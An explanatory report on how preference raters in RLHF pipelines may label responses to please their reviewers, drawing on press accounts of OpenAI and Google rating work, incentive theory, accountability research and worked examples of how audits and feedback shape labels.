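# Preference raters who work for the reviewer's approval: causes, effects on reward models, and audit design

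## How preference labels are made, reviewed and used

Preference labelling is a step in training chatbots and other language models. A person reads two or more of a model's responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers collect many of these judgements and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which learns to score any response. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

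Many preference raters are contractors, and a reviewer checks their work. The reviewer can approve, correct or reject a judgement, and a rater who collects enough rejections may lose the job. Raters therefore have reason to look for both the better response and the one the reviewer will accept. These are often the same response. When they differ, a rater can learn to choose the one the reviewer will accept, and the resulting label looks exactly like an honest one.

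Companies and journalists use the job titles loosely (some press reports call the people who rate ChatGPT's answers "prompt reviewers"), so the terms need defining. A *rater* is a person paid to compare or score AI responses for training or evaluation. A *reviewer* is a person, or sometimes a model, who checks a rater's work. *Approval* is the reviewer's favourable verdict, whether or not the label is right. An *audit* is any check of a sample of a rater's work that ends in a score, a comment or a sanction. *Response quality* is how well a response serves the user, as judged by careful, informed people with enough time. Reviewers seldom have enough time, which makes *checkable cues* important. These are features that a reviewer can verify quickly without redoing the judgement, such as the length of a response or a guideline that the rater cites.

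### From prompt to reward model

Developers pay for human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer usually buys the comparisons from a vendor. They agree on long written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the developer can expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the late ones.

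Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet. Response A gives the important warning in two sentences. Response B has five paragraphs, with headings and a line about seeing a doctor, but omits the warning. The rater picks A and writes a short reason for the choice, called the *justification*. The two responses and the label "A is better" make up a *preference pair*. If the pair falls into a reviewer's sample, the reviewer reads the choice and the justification, perhaps skims the responses, and sends back a verdict. If the reviewer marks the rater down because B looked more thorough, the rater learns that this reviewer favors responses that look thorough. Unlike knowledge of ibuprofen, this will help the rater with the next verdict.

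The most detailed recent account of rating in practice comes from leaked documents about Project Lily, in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read users' ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. According to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the rater reads the prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. Punto Informatico, an Italian news site, reported that the summary is one sentence long and that the rater compares four responses and has to mark at least three points that match or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants. The rater scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and defends the choice in writing.

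The raters mostly judge manner. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they check whether a reply answers the question and whether it flatters or patronises the user, overuses emojis or presents human experiences as the chatbot's own, and they flag factual errors only when these are obvious. The pay was good for this kind of work, at over $50 an hour, but one contractor called the job "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

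A reviewer can easily check whether the rater marked three points and wrote a one-sentence summary. But to judge whether a response deserved a 5 or a 3, the reviewer has to read the conversation and all four responses.

Four scored responses can yield up to six preference pairs. Lambert describes one simple method, which pairs the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. More commonly, raters state a preference directly on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-step scale allows a tie, while an eight-step scale forces a choice. Developers have often reduced these grades to a plain A or B before training the reward model, so the label records neither the strength of the preference nor the rater's justification.

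The standard way to learn from such labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who studied rankings built from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two, and 95% when it leads by three.

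Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns higher probability to the choices raters recorded. A label for A raises r_A and lowers r_B in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the formula had given to the recorded choice. If the reward model had scored B two points above A, the formula gave A a 12% chance, so a label for A brings a correction of 0.88. If A already led by two points, the correction is only 0.12. If a rater labels B the winner of the ibuprofen pair because they have learned to expect the reviewer's taste, the label raises r_B and lowers r_A instead. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so the label has the same effect whether the rater preferred B or expected the reviewer to prefer it.

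### Verdicts and what follows from them

Some of OpenAI's contractors review the work of other contractors, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand workers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers write feedback on the work and look for raters who have used AI to do it. The signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, but reviewers are not allowed to tell a rater which signs they found. Mercor, a company that hires many of these contractors, told Cox that it removes an expert from the project immediately once it confirms AI use.

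Google uses a contractor, GlobalLogic, to rate Gemini's output. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten of its current and former employees for a Guardian article in September 2025, which Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who have more specialised knowledge. One employee described a task close to the textbook case, in which the rater reads a prompt and two sample responses, chooses the response that better fits the guidelines, and rates any violations. Another rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. A supervisor told a third to "just get the numbers done". Rolling layoffs since the start of 2025 had cut the workforce to roughly 1,500.

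Google disputes part of what this implies. It told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* carried nearly the same statement in December 2024. If Google is right, a bad habit among these raters would first distort its measurements, and would affect the models only through decisions people base on those measurements. We can therefore learn a good deal from the Guardian's evidence about working under review, but not much about what goes into a reward model.

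*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they must do to stay in good standing. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Some workers received rejections without explanation. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted discontented workers, and the respondents' jobs ranged from search rating to content moderation, so the percentages are not estimates for preference raters.

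In one interview, a business specialist who had worked for the platform Outlier recalled that someone without that expertise marked down a response, which meant having to appeal. Managers, unwilling to put in the effort for a proper appeal, often told workers to raise their average with more good work instead. A worker who hears this learns that the mark will stand whether or not it was right, and that recovering a good average depends on producing work the next reviewer will pass.

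### What an audit compares the rater with

"Quality control" covers several procedures that have little in common and are best sorted by the standard each one holds the rater to. Every one of these standards is a proxy for response quality.

The commonest is probably a reviewer's reading of the submitted work, which compares the rater with the reviewer's opinion. Reviewers at an annotation firm in Buenos Aires confirmed or corrected what their colleagues had labelled, and the OpenAI reviewers do something similar when they write comments. The weakness lies in the order of events. A reviewer who sees the choice and the justification first forms an opinion that the rater has already had a chance to shape. (With a *blind second label* the reviewer chooses before seeing either.)

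Checking work against a list of required features takes less effort from everyone. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom drew boxes and outlines on images for self-driving cars, along with ten people who manage annotation work and twelve AI practitioners who depend on it. Some firms ran scripts that searched for missing boxes and wrong attributes, so human checkers could look at finer points such as the size of a box. This suits image work, where a missing box is an error. Project Lily's three marked points could be checked in a similar way, but a preference label can meet every requirement on such a list and still name the worse response.

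*Gold items* are tasks with answers fixed in advance, which the vendor uses to check the rater's answers. The vendor mixes them with ordinary tasks, ideally so that the rater cannot tell them apart. The value of the check depends on who wrote the answer key and how. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about weekly quality-control tasks, which may be gold items.

A firm can also compare a rater with others by giving several people the same pair of responses, as GlobalLogic did with Google's raters. This costs more because the firm pays several people for one label. It also cannot catch errors that the raters share, such as those they make because they have all learned what the same reviewer likes.

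When Google's raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, so each rater was compared with whatever position the group agreed on. One rater complained that the more domineering person tended to win. In the "alignment meetings" at an annotation firm in Sofia, a manager instead brought workers into line with the client's instructions, which the workers did not negotiate.

Firms combine these procedures. In the Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied, one quality checker reviewed the work of four or five annotators, inspecting every attribute in every file. A senior checker then reviewed a sample, and a project manager did a final check before delivery. Annotators received their errors the next morning to redo, on top of their daily target. After three rounds, accuracy was usually about 98%, and some companies demanded zero errors. According to the researchers, the firms treated data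 quality as a set of measurable performance metrics like these. The accuracy rate depends on the checkers' judgments as well as the data, so it doesn't capture mistakes that checkers and annotators both make.

### Approval-seeking and what resembles it

In this report, a rater seeks approval when they choose, score or justify according to what they think the reviewer will accept rather than which response is better. The motive needn't be cynical, or even conscious. Four other things can produce similar patterns in the data.

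Working for the reviewer's approval is hardest to distinguish from learning the standard correctly, because feedback is meant to change what raters do. Project Lily's guidelines rule out replies in which ChatGPT speaks as if it had a career as a chef, and a rater who used to enjoy such replies and now marks them down has learned the job. In image labelling, a client of one Indian firm rejected a batch because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. An annotator who separates them next time is guessing at the client's wishes but is also labelling correctly, because the client's purpose determines which labels are correct. With preference labels, there is more room for the reviewer's wishes to differ from the correct label. The user with the blood pressure tablet needs the warning whatever the reviewer thinks of short answers.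 Auditors can look for the difference with a *cue-conflict pair*, in which the response with more of some cue is known to be the worse one. A rater who has learned the real standard will still pick the better response.

Careless raters also make errors, but those errors don't lean towards what the reviewer likes. One contractor told Cox they paid "zero attention" and chose at random. Raters who paste in an AI's answer are also mostly saving effort. A rater can be careless and still work for the reviewer's approval. Given fifteen minutes, they may choose hastily and spend the remaining time on a justification the reviewer will accept.

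The same contractor sometimes sabotaged the ratings by picking the worst response on purpose. According to the fuller quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, with hundreds of others rating too. Unlike a careless rater, a consistent saboteur would do worse than chance on easy pairs. But saboteurs who want to keep the job have to satisfy the reviewer, so their justifications may look as good as anyone's.

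Raters' own tastes also affect their labels. Some raters liked long answers with headings before they ever had a reviewer. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data and attributes them to issues within the people who judge. A dataset that favours long answers is therefore weak evidence of approval-seeking. Better evidence would be the same rater favouring long answers under a reviewer who likes them and short answers under a reviewer who doesn't.

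The nearest thing to direct testimony comes from image annotators. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks inside two image-annotation firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there, at other annotation companies and at a computer vision company in Berlin. When asked what quality meant, people at the annotation companies said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects. In Buenos Aires, a team had to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station, and its quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Elisabeth, a reviewer there, recalled an earlier project in which she had felt sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. Miceli and colleagues argue that in such cases annotators ask what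 the client would want instead of what the data contains.

This is good evidence that people who label data for a living can try to match the judgement of whoever is above them, but it bears only indirectly on preference raters. The speaker was a quality analyst thinking about a client, and the team was competing with other firms for a contract on a task it found unusually ambiguous. The researchers had also chosen firms with clear hierarchies, where they expected to be able to trace labels back to the people who decided them. Most annotators in the study thought the labels were obvious and did not feel that anyone was imposing anything on them.

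The reports on OpenAI and Google and the American survey show that preference raters work with unclear metrics, shifting guidelines, unexplained rejections and the threat of removal. Seeking the reviewer's approval would make sense under those conditions, but none of these sources compares what raters chose under review with what the same raters would have chosen without it. It seems reasonable to me to infer that the conditions affect raters' choices, but the size of the effect is unknown, and it could well differ between a vendor that reads justifications and one that relies on gold items.

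## Why a rater may work for the reviewer's approval

There is no answer key for which of two responses is better, so a reviewer can usually compare a rater's choice only with their own opinion. Firms have the same problem when they evaluate workers subjectively. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, even if the supervisor doesn't want flattery.

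### Pay that depends on agreement

The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some number X. A worker can study the question to produce an estimate S, which has less error the harder the worker tries. The boss also has a noisier estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates contain, the boss can reward effort only by paying according to how close S is to B.

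The scheme works so far because both estimates scatter around X, so a worker who studies harder will on average land nearer to the boss. But if the worker can also pick up hints about B, for instance from a remark or from earlier verdicts, the worker earns most by reporting the best guess at B, which differs from the best guess at X.

A little algebra gives the size of the difference. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with variance s² for the worker's estimate and b² for the boss's. The worker also has a hint H about the boss's estimate, with error variance h², and knows nothing else about X. The hint deserves some weight even from an honest worker, because the boss's opinion is evidence about X. The two weights are:

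Weight on the hint when estimating X = s² / (s² + b² + h²)

Weight on the hint when predicting B = (s² + b²) / (s² + b² + h²)

Working for approval therefore adds b² / (s² + b² + h²) to the weight on the hint. Take a rater who scores responses from 1 to 7, with s² = 1, b² = 4 and h² = 1. The rater's own reading suggests a score of 3, and past verdicts suggest the reviewer will favor a 6. The best estimate of the response's quality is 3.5, but the score most likely to please the reviewer is 5.5. The distortion disappears if the reviewer makes no errors (b² = 0). It also shrinks as the hint gets vaguer (as h² grows), which is a reason to hide the reviewer's views from the rater.

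When the rater has to choose between A and B, they must either keep their honest choice or reverse it completely. They will reverse it whenever the reviewer seems more likely than not to prefer the other response.

In Prendergast's model, the wish to conform comes from the incentive pay a firm uses to make people work. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Economists dispute how general this trade-off is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. So conformity results from particular contracts, and a firm could in principle write a better one. Workers would presumably have to understand that contract, though, and most of the data workers in the American survey were unsure even how to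 stay in good standing.

A different objection, from Overcoming Bias, is that a boss in the model should hide B until the last moment, since revealing it earlier would remove all power to encourage effort, but the real bosses of yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. One explanation in the post is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Annotation firms have similar layers of checkers, and a reviewer who kept disagreeing with raters might be blamed for it. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, likewise list the creation of yes-men among the problems with monitoring supervisors' decisions directly.

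Reviewers of AI training data also have a more innocent reason to reveal what they think. They have to tell raters who have misread the guidelines, and every such correction also shows the rater something about the reviewer. Even competition among raters may not help. *Yes Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, presents a model in which employees who compete for rank can end up making decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. Raters on a project with rolling layoffs are arguably competing in this way.

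### Effort moves to the part that someone measures

A rater who gives no thought to the reviewer's taste can still drift away from careful judgement, simply because the job has several parts and the reviewer can check only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when these parts compete for a worker's attention. Their leading example was the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils the answers.)

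Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. They assume that the contractor enjoys working up to a point, and that an hour on one part of the job is as tiring as an hour on any other. With a fixed wage, the contractor works up to that point and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the homeowner can simply ask for care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on detail reduces the bonus, so the contractor puts all the effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

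For a preference rater, reading the responses closely is the part that is hard to measure, and writing a tidy justification is the part that is easy to measure. Real raters are unlikely to abandon reading altogether, since many of them would like to get the answer right. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows for this. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best rate of reward for the measured part is:

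α = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured part, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured part, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra minute on the justification is worth 1 to the developer, an extra minute of reading is worth 3, and each extra minute on the justification takes half a minute from reading. Then α = 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the developer would gain by discouraging polished justifications, even though each one has some value.

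Judging people by outcomes instead would avoid some of this, but firms can rarely do so with preference labels because no later event reveals which response was better. That leaves what psychologists call process accountability, which means checking how someone reached a decision. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* describes critics' fear that it will lead intelligence analysts to waste mental effort on convincing superiors of their rigor. People can manipulate outcomes too. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses for raising earnings each year, they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services.

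The strongest evidence for these theories comes from other kinds of work. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999) reviewed the research and found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, but less that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. Little was known then about incentives for workers whose output is hard to measure, a group that includes preference raters. The theory is a reasonable guide to how incentives will change raters' behavior, but it can't predict the size of the change.

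### What a rejection has to cost

An invented example shows how these incentives might look to a rater. Suppose careful judgement takes 12 minutes a task and wins approval 85% of the time. Following checkable cues takes 4 minutes and wins approval 78% of the time. Let L be the cost of a rejection, measured in minutes of earnings, including unpaid corrections, time spent on appeals and any greater risk of losing the job. The expected cost of a task is then:

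Careful judgement: 12 + 0.15 × L

Following cues: 4 + 0.22 × L

Careful judgement takes 8 more minutes per task and avoids 7 rejections in every 100 tasks. It is worthwhile for the rater only if L, the loss from each rejection, is greater than 8 / 0.07, or about 114 minutes. At $50 an hour, that is about $95.

Now suppose a better audit cuts the approval rate for following cues to 50% and leaves the careful rater's at 85%. The gap in approval grows from 7 to 35 percentage points, and the threshold falls to 8 / 0.35, or about 23 minutes. The firm could instead leave the audit alone and raise the penalty, but careful raters would pay for that as well, because the reviewer still rejects 15% of their work. The expected cost of a task in minutes would be:

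| Audit and penalty | Careful judgement | Following cues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original audit, rejection costs 60 minutes | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Original audit, rejection costs 120 minutes | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| Better audit, rejection costs 30 minutes | 16.5 | 19.0 |

Doubling the penalty from 60 to 120 minutes means careful judgement takes only slightly less time overall than working for approval, and it adds 9 minutes a task to the careful rater's time. The better audit gives careful judgement a clearer advantage with a quarter of that penalty. An audit that can distinguish the two ways of working therefore favours careful judgement more than a harsher penalty does, and is less likely to drive careful raters out of the job.

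If the reviewer checks only one task in ten, at random, the original threshold rises to about 1,140 minutes, or 19 hours of earnings for each rejection. With the better audit, it is just under 4 hours. The risk of dismissal could still make careful judgement worthwhile, even under the original audit. If one rejection adds a 5% chance of losing a job worth 400 hours of earnings, it costs the rater an expected 20 hours of earnings, just above the 19-hour threshold.

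But threats of this kind work only while careful judgement has the higher approval rate. If the reviewer likes the cues so much that following them wins approval 88% of the time, no penalty is large enough, and each increase gives the rater more reason to follow the cues. Threats can also fail under a strict time limit, because a rater with only 10 minutes for a task can't choose the careful method, however large the penalty.

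The example assumes that raters know these rates, value every minute saved and don't care whether the label is right. Few people fit that description exactly. A rater who takes some pride in the work would choose careful judgement at a lower L, while one paid by the hour might gain little from saving time.

### Shifting without calculating

People also adjust to an audience when no money is at stake. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some participants heard that their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's views, and the rest knew that those views were consistently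 liberal or consistently conservative. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before giving their opinions on seven-point scales, and half gave their opinions first.

Among those who wrote their thoughts first, people who expected a liberal partner gave more liberal answers, averaging 5.49 against 4.80 for the anonymous group. Those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. When participants didn't know their partner's views, their opinions hardly changed, but they weighed more sides of each issue and seemed to anticipate objections. Their notes scored 2.05 for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.56 for the anonymous group.

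People who gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts did not shift towards their audience, although they too knew whom they would be talking to. Tetlock and colleagues had expected both groups to shift more or less automatically. They concluded that people had shifted by trying to see the issue as their partner would. Their written thoughts also tended to lean towards the partner's side. A rater who does the same with a reviewer may come to believe sincerely that the reviewer's favourite is the better response.

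Participants who expected to defend an opinion they had already given put their thinking into justifying themselves, and wrote simpler, more one-sided notes than anonymous participants did. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors also score responses before defending the scores in writing, so their justifications may make a close decision look clear to reviewers.

How far this carries over to preference rating is uncertain. The participants gave opinions on political questions with no agreed answer, and they expected to meet an equal who had no power over their income. A reviewer's power might make raters conform more, but raters also judge responses that can be plainly right or wrong, which might make them conform less. The study gives little reason to think that hiring people with the right personality would solve the problem, because socially anxious participants, whom the researchers had expected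 to shift most, did not shift more than others.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the large literature on accountability to ask when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse, and whether it changes people's thinking or only what they say. Tetlock and Mellers summarise the research as showing that accountability can make people better at judging probabilities and more attentive to evidence against their own view. It can also make them defensive and more easily distracted by information of little value.

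Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, demonstrated the distraction with 160 students. In one task, participants predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some of them also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. At least 80% of the people who checked these facts beforehand had judged each one useless for predicting grades. Yet the facts moved the average prediction closer to an ordinary grade, from 0.58 points away to 0.32 among participants who answered anonymously, and from 0.62 to 0.11 among those who expected an interview about their reasoning.

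Accountable participants went wrong partly because they worked harder. One took Robert's occasional sport as a sign of energy and therefore of good grades, and another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. They also made better use of extra facts that did matter, so accountability made them use more information without making them better at telling what was relevant. A rater under review might similarly find reasons to care about the headings in the long ibuprofen answer, when only the missing warning matters.

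*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) found that the effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that the ordinary rules of conversation applied. People normally assume that someone who tells them a fact thinks it is relevant. If that assumption explains the effect, a guideline that lists formatting as a consideration may lead raters to give it weight even in pairs where it is irrelevant to the answer.

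Some evidence also comes from professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies used their own impressions and research data to predict how much consumers would like 12 advertisements. When they expected to justify their predictions, research and account staff relied more on the data, while creative staff relied on it less. Each group moved towards the kind of evidence its supervisors were likely to favour. Accountability also made the staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas the students who made predictions about Robert had become less confident. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the review has improved the label.

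### When approval and quality coincide

The main objection is that working for approval does no harm if reviewers judge well, and sometimes that is true. In the algebra above, the distortion falls to zero when the reviewer makes no errors, and a rater without medical training would probably improve by learning to predict what a good pharmacist will say about ibuprofen. Some dependence on a superior is also healthy. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts who answered only to one another might start writing only for one another. But approval and quality coincide in practice only if several conditions hold, and having a skilled reviewer satisfies only some of them.

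Reviewers need time to use their skill. If each rater spends 12 minutes on a task and one reviewer checks all the work of five raters, a workload like that in the Indian image-labelling firms, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes per task. That may be enough to read a justification and skim two responses, but it is rarely enough to notice what a response has left out, so even a skilled reviewer may fall back on the same cues as the rater.

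The rater must also have no easier way to predict the reviewer's verdict than judging the responses. This condition can fail even with a perfect reviewer. If the longer response is better in 780 of a batch's 1,000 pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one wins approval on 78% of the pairs the reviewer checks. The other 220 labels are wrong, and all of them favour length. If the reviewer checks and corrects a random tenth of the batch, about 198 wrong labels remain. The rater can rely on length because the penalty for a rejection is too small to make careful judgement worthwhile.

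A rater's verdict should depend on the responses, not on how easily the rater can defend it. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) studied an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants almost the same things, except that they disagree about the value of rejecting every project. When that value is in a middle range, the adviser leans towards recommending projects that look better, even when both of them would gain more from another one. A rater could face a similar temptation even when both rater and reviewer are conscientious and sensible. For example, a short answer with a warning may be the better response, but if the reviewer is likely to reject a choice that looks odd, the rater may choose the answer that is easier to accept.

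Even when all of these conditions hold, the developer may be paying for two opinions and getting one. Suppose a rater and a reviewer are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If the rater learns to predict the reviewer perfectly, they agree on every pair. A developer that measured quality by agreement would record a large improvement, but only 80% of the agreed labels would be correct.

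## Which cues raters learn from feedback, and how

Raters must learn what a reviewer approves of before they can work for that approval. They learn it from scores and written comments on their own work, corrected examples, disputes over verdicts, changes to the guidelines, and other raters.

### What a rater hears back

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives an unusually detailed account of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. In a paid training stage, new raters compared summaries and, for some pairs, immediately learned which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later they could show raters cases of disagreement. They also ran a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

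The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rule for trading one against another, describing that as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Raters therefore relied on feedback to guide them through the hardest part of the job. This seems to have worked, since on one set of comparisons raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Discussion also mattered. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can catch mistakes, but it can also let the most forceful person present decide, as one of Google's raters complained about consensus meetings.

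For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first could respond. Disputing feedback can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it also shows the rater which arguments reviewers accept. The developers of *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, gave annotators individual reports and held group debriefings. Meta analysed the quality of its preference data partly to give annotators "systematic, actionable feedback", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Guideline updates reach every rater on a project at once, so a rule that corrects one rater's habit can create a new habit in many others.

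Worked examples can teach something different from the rules they illustrate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for an NVIDIA dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs. Under these guidelines, raters should penalise unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. But in both of the published examples where the two responses are acceptable, the longer one wins. In one, an answer on photosynthesis about twice as long as its rival wins for its style, formatting and extra facts. In the other, a 50-word answer on renewable energy beats a 43-word one, again for its extra information. The longer answer loses only in a third example, where it contains factual errors and labels a list with capital letters although the user asked for lower case. A rater could reasonably conclude from these examples that the longer answer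 wins unless it has an obvious fault.

A vendor may also teach a habit to its whole workforce. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found that labels from the vendor Scale AI clustered around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those from another vendor, Translated, clustered around no preference. They suggested that Scale AI might "explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts differed in difficulty. Neither explanation fully fits the evidence, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for the earlier NVIDIA dataset, where the labels clustered in the middle, and the prompts for its coding tasks came from the same collection as Translated's. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or coding prompts may produce bigger differences between responses.

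### From "not thorough enough" to "choose the longer answer"

An invented exchange shows how a rater could turn a reviewer's mostly fair comments into a bad rule. The rater chooses between a short and a long answer in each pair, and the reviewer comments on four of the choices.

| Question | Rater's choice | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| How to descale a kettle | Short answer, with a one-line justification | "Not thorough enough." |
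| How to reset a router | Short answer, with a full paragraph of justification | "Still not thorough. The other one covers more." |
| How to renew a passport | Long answer | "Good, very thorough." |
| Whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure tablet | Long answer, which omits the warning | Approved without comment |

The first comment could refer to the justification, the rater's reading or the chosen answer. The rater tries a longer justification, and the second comment shows that this guess was wrong. Suppose the reviewer was right both times because each short answer left out a step the user needed. Two rules now fit everything the rater has heard: choosing the answer that omits nothing important, or choosing the longer answer. The passport comment supports both, and the second rule takes only a moment to apply. The rules first lead to different choices on the ibuprofen question,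 where the reviewer hurriedly approves the wrong one.

Even a perfect reviewer might not expose the shortcut quickly. Suppose the longer response is better in 78% of pairs, as in the earlier example, and the reviewer comments on five randomly chosen tasks. A rater who always picks the longer response has a 29% chance (0.78⁵) of getting five approvals. If the reviewer overlooks half of the rater's errors, that chance rises to 56% (0.89⁵). If the reviewer checks one task in ten, the rater will have submitted about fifty labels by the fifth review.

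Raters are probably easiest to teach, well or badly, when they have no firm view of their own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct their preferences on the spot from situational cues, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training. They found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They did not study reviewers, but a reviewer's recent comment would be an obvious cue for a rater who can't decide.

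### Cues in the rater's paperwork

Length, headings and lists are part of the responses, while rubric keywords, guideline citations and long justifications are part of the rater's paperwork. A reward model normally learns from the responses and the label alone. If a rater picks the better response and then fills the justification with approved words, the label is still correct. Paperwork can affect the reward model only if it changes the rater's choice or if the developer uses the justifications as training data.

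A reviewer can spot keywords such as "accurate" or "follows instructions" without opening the responses. In an honest justification, these words point the reviewer to a claim worth checking. But a rater can write "accurate" without having checked anything, and can consider accuracy without using the word. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found common words related to helpfulness, such as "useful" and "instruction", in 11.0% of its justifications, while a language model judged that 77.5% of them discussed helpfulness. For correctness, the figures were 12.9% and 61.4%. A reviewer who insisted on the keywords would therefore have marked down many raters who had considered helpfulness or correctness, and taught them to use the words next time.

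Guideline citations take slightly longer to check, because the reviewer has to find the rule. They are strong evidence when the rule settles which response is better, as with the user who asked for lower-case letters. But often a rater can find a rule in favour of either response. Under the NVIDIA guidelines, a rater could justify choosing a long answer by citing the rule that incomplete answers are less correct, or a short one by citing the rule against irrelevant information. The reviewer has to read the responses to know which rule applies.

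Having to justify a label can change which answer a rater chooses. To defend the short ibuprofen answer, a rater must explain a drug interaction to a reviewer who may know nothing about it. To defend the long one, the rater can cite the rule favouring better formatting, and the reviewer can confirm the formatting at a glance. The guidelines rank correctness above formatting, but that helps only if the reviewer knows that the long answer lacks the warning. A rater who expects to be doubted may choose the long answer because it is easier to defend. Requiring a long justification creates a similar temptation, since it is easier to fill a paragraph about an answer with many visible features than about one that is short and right.

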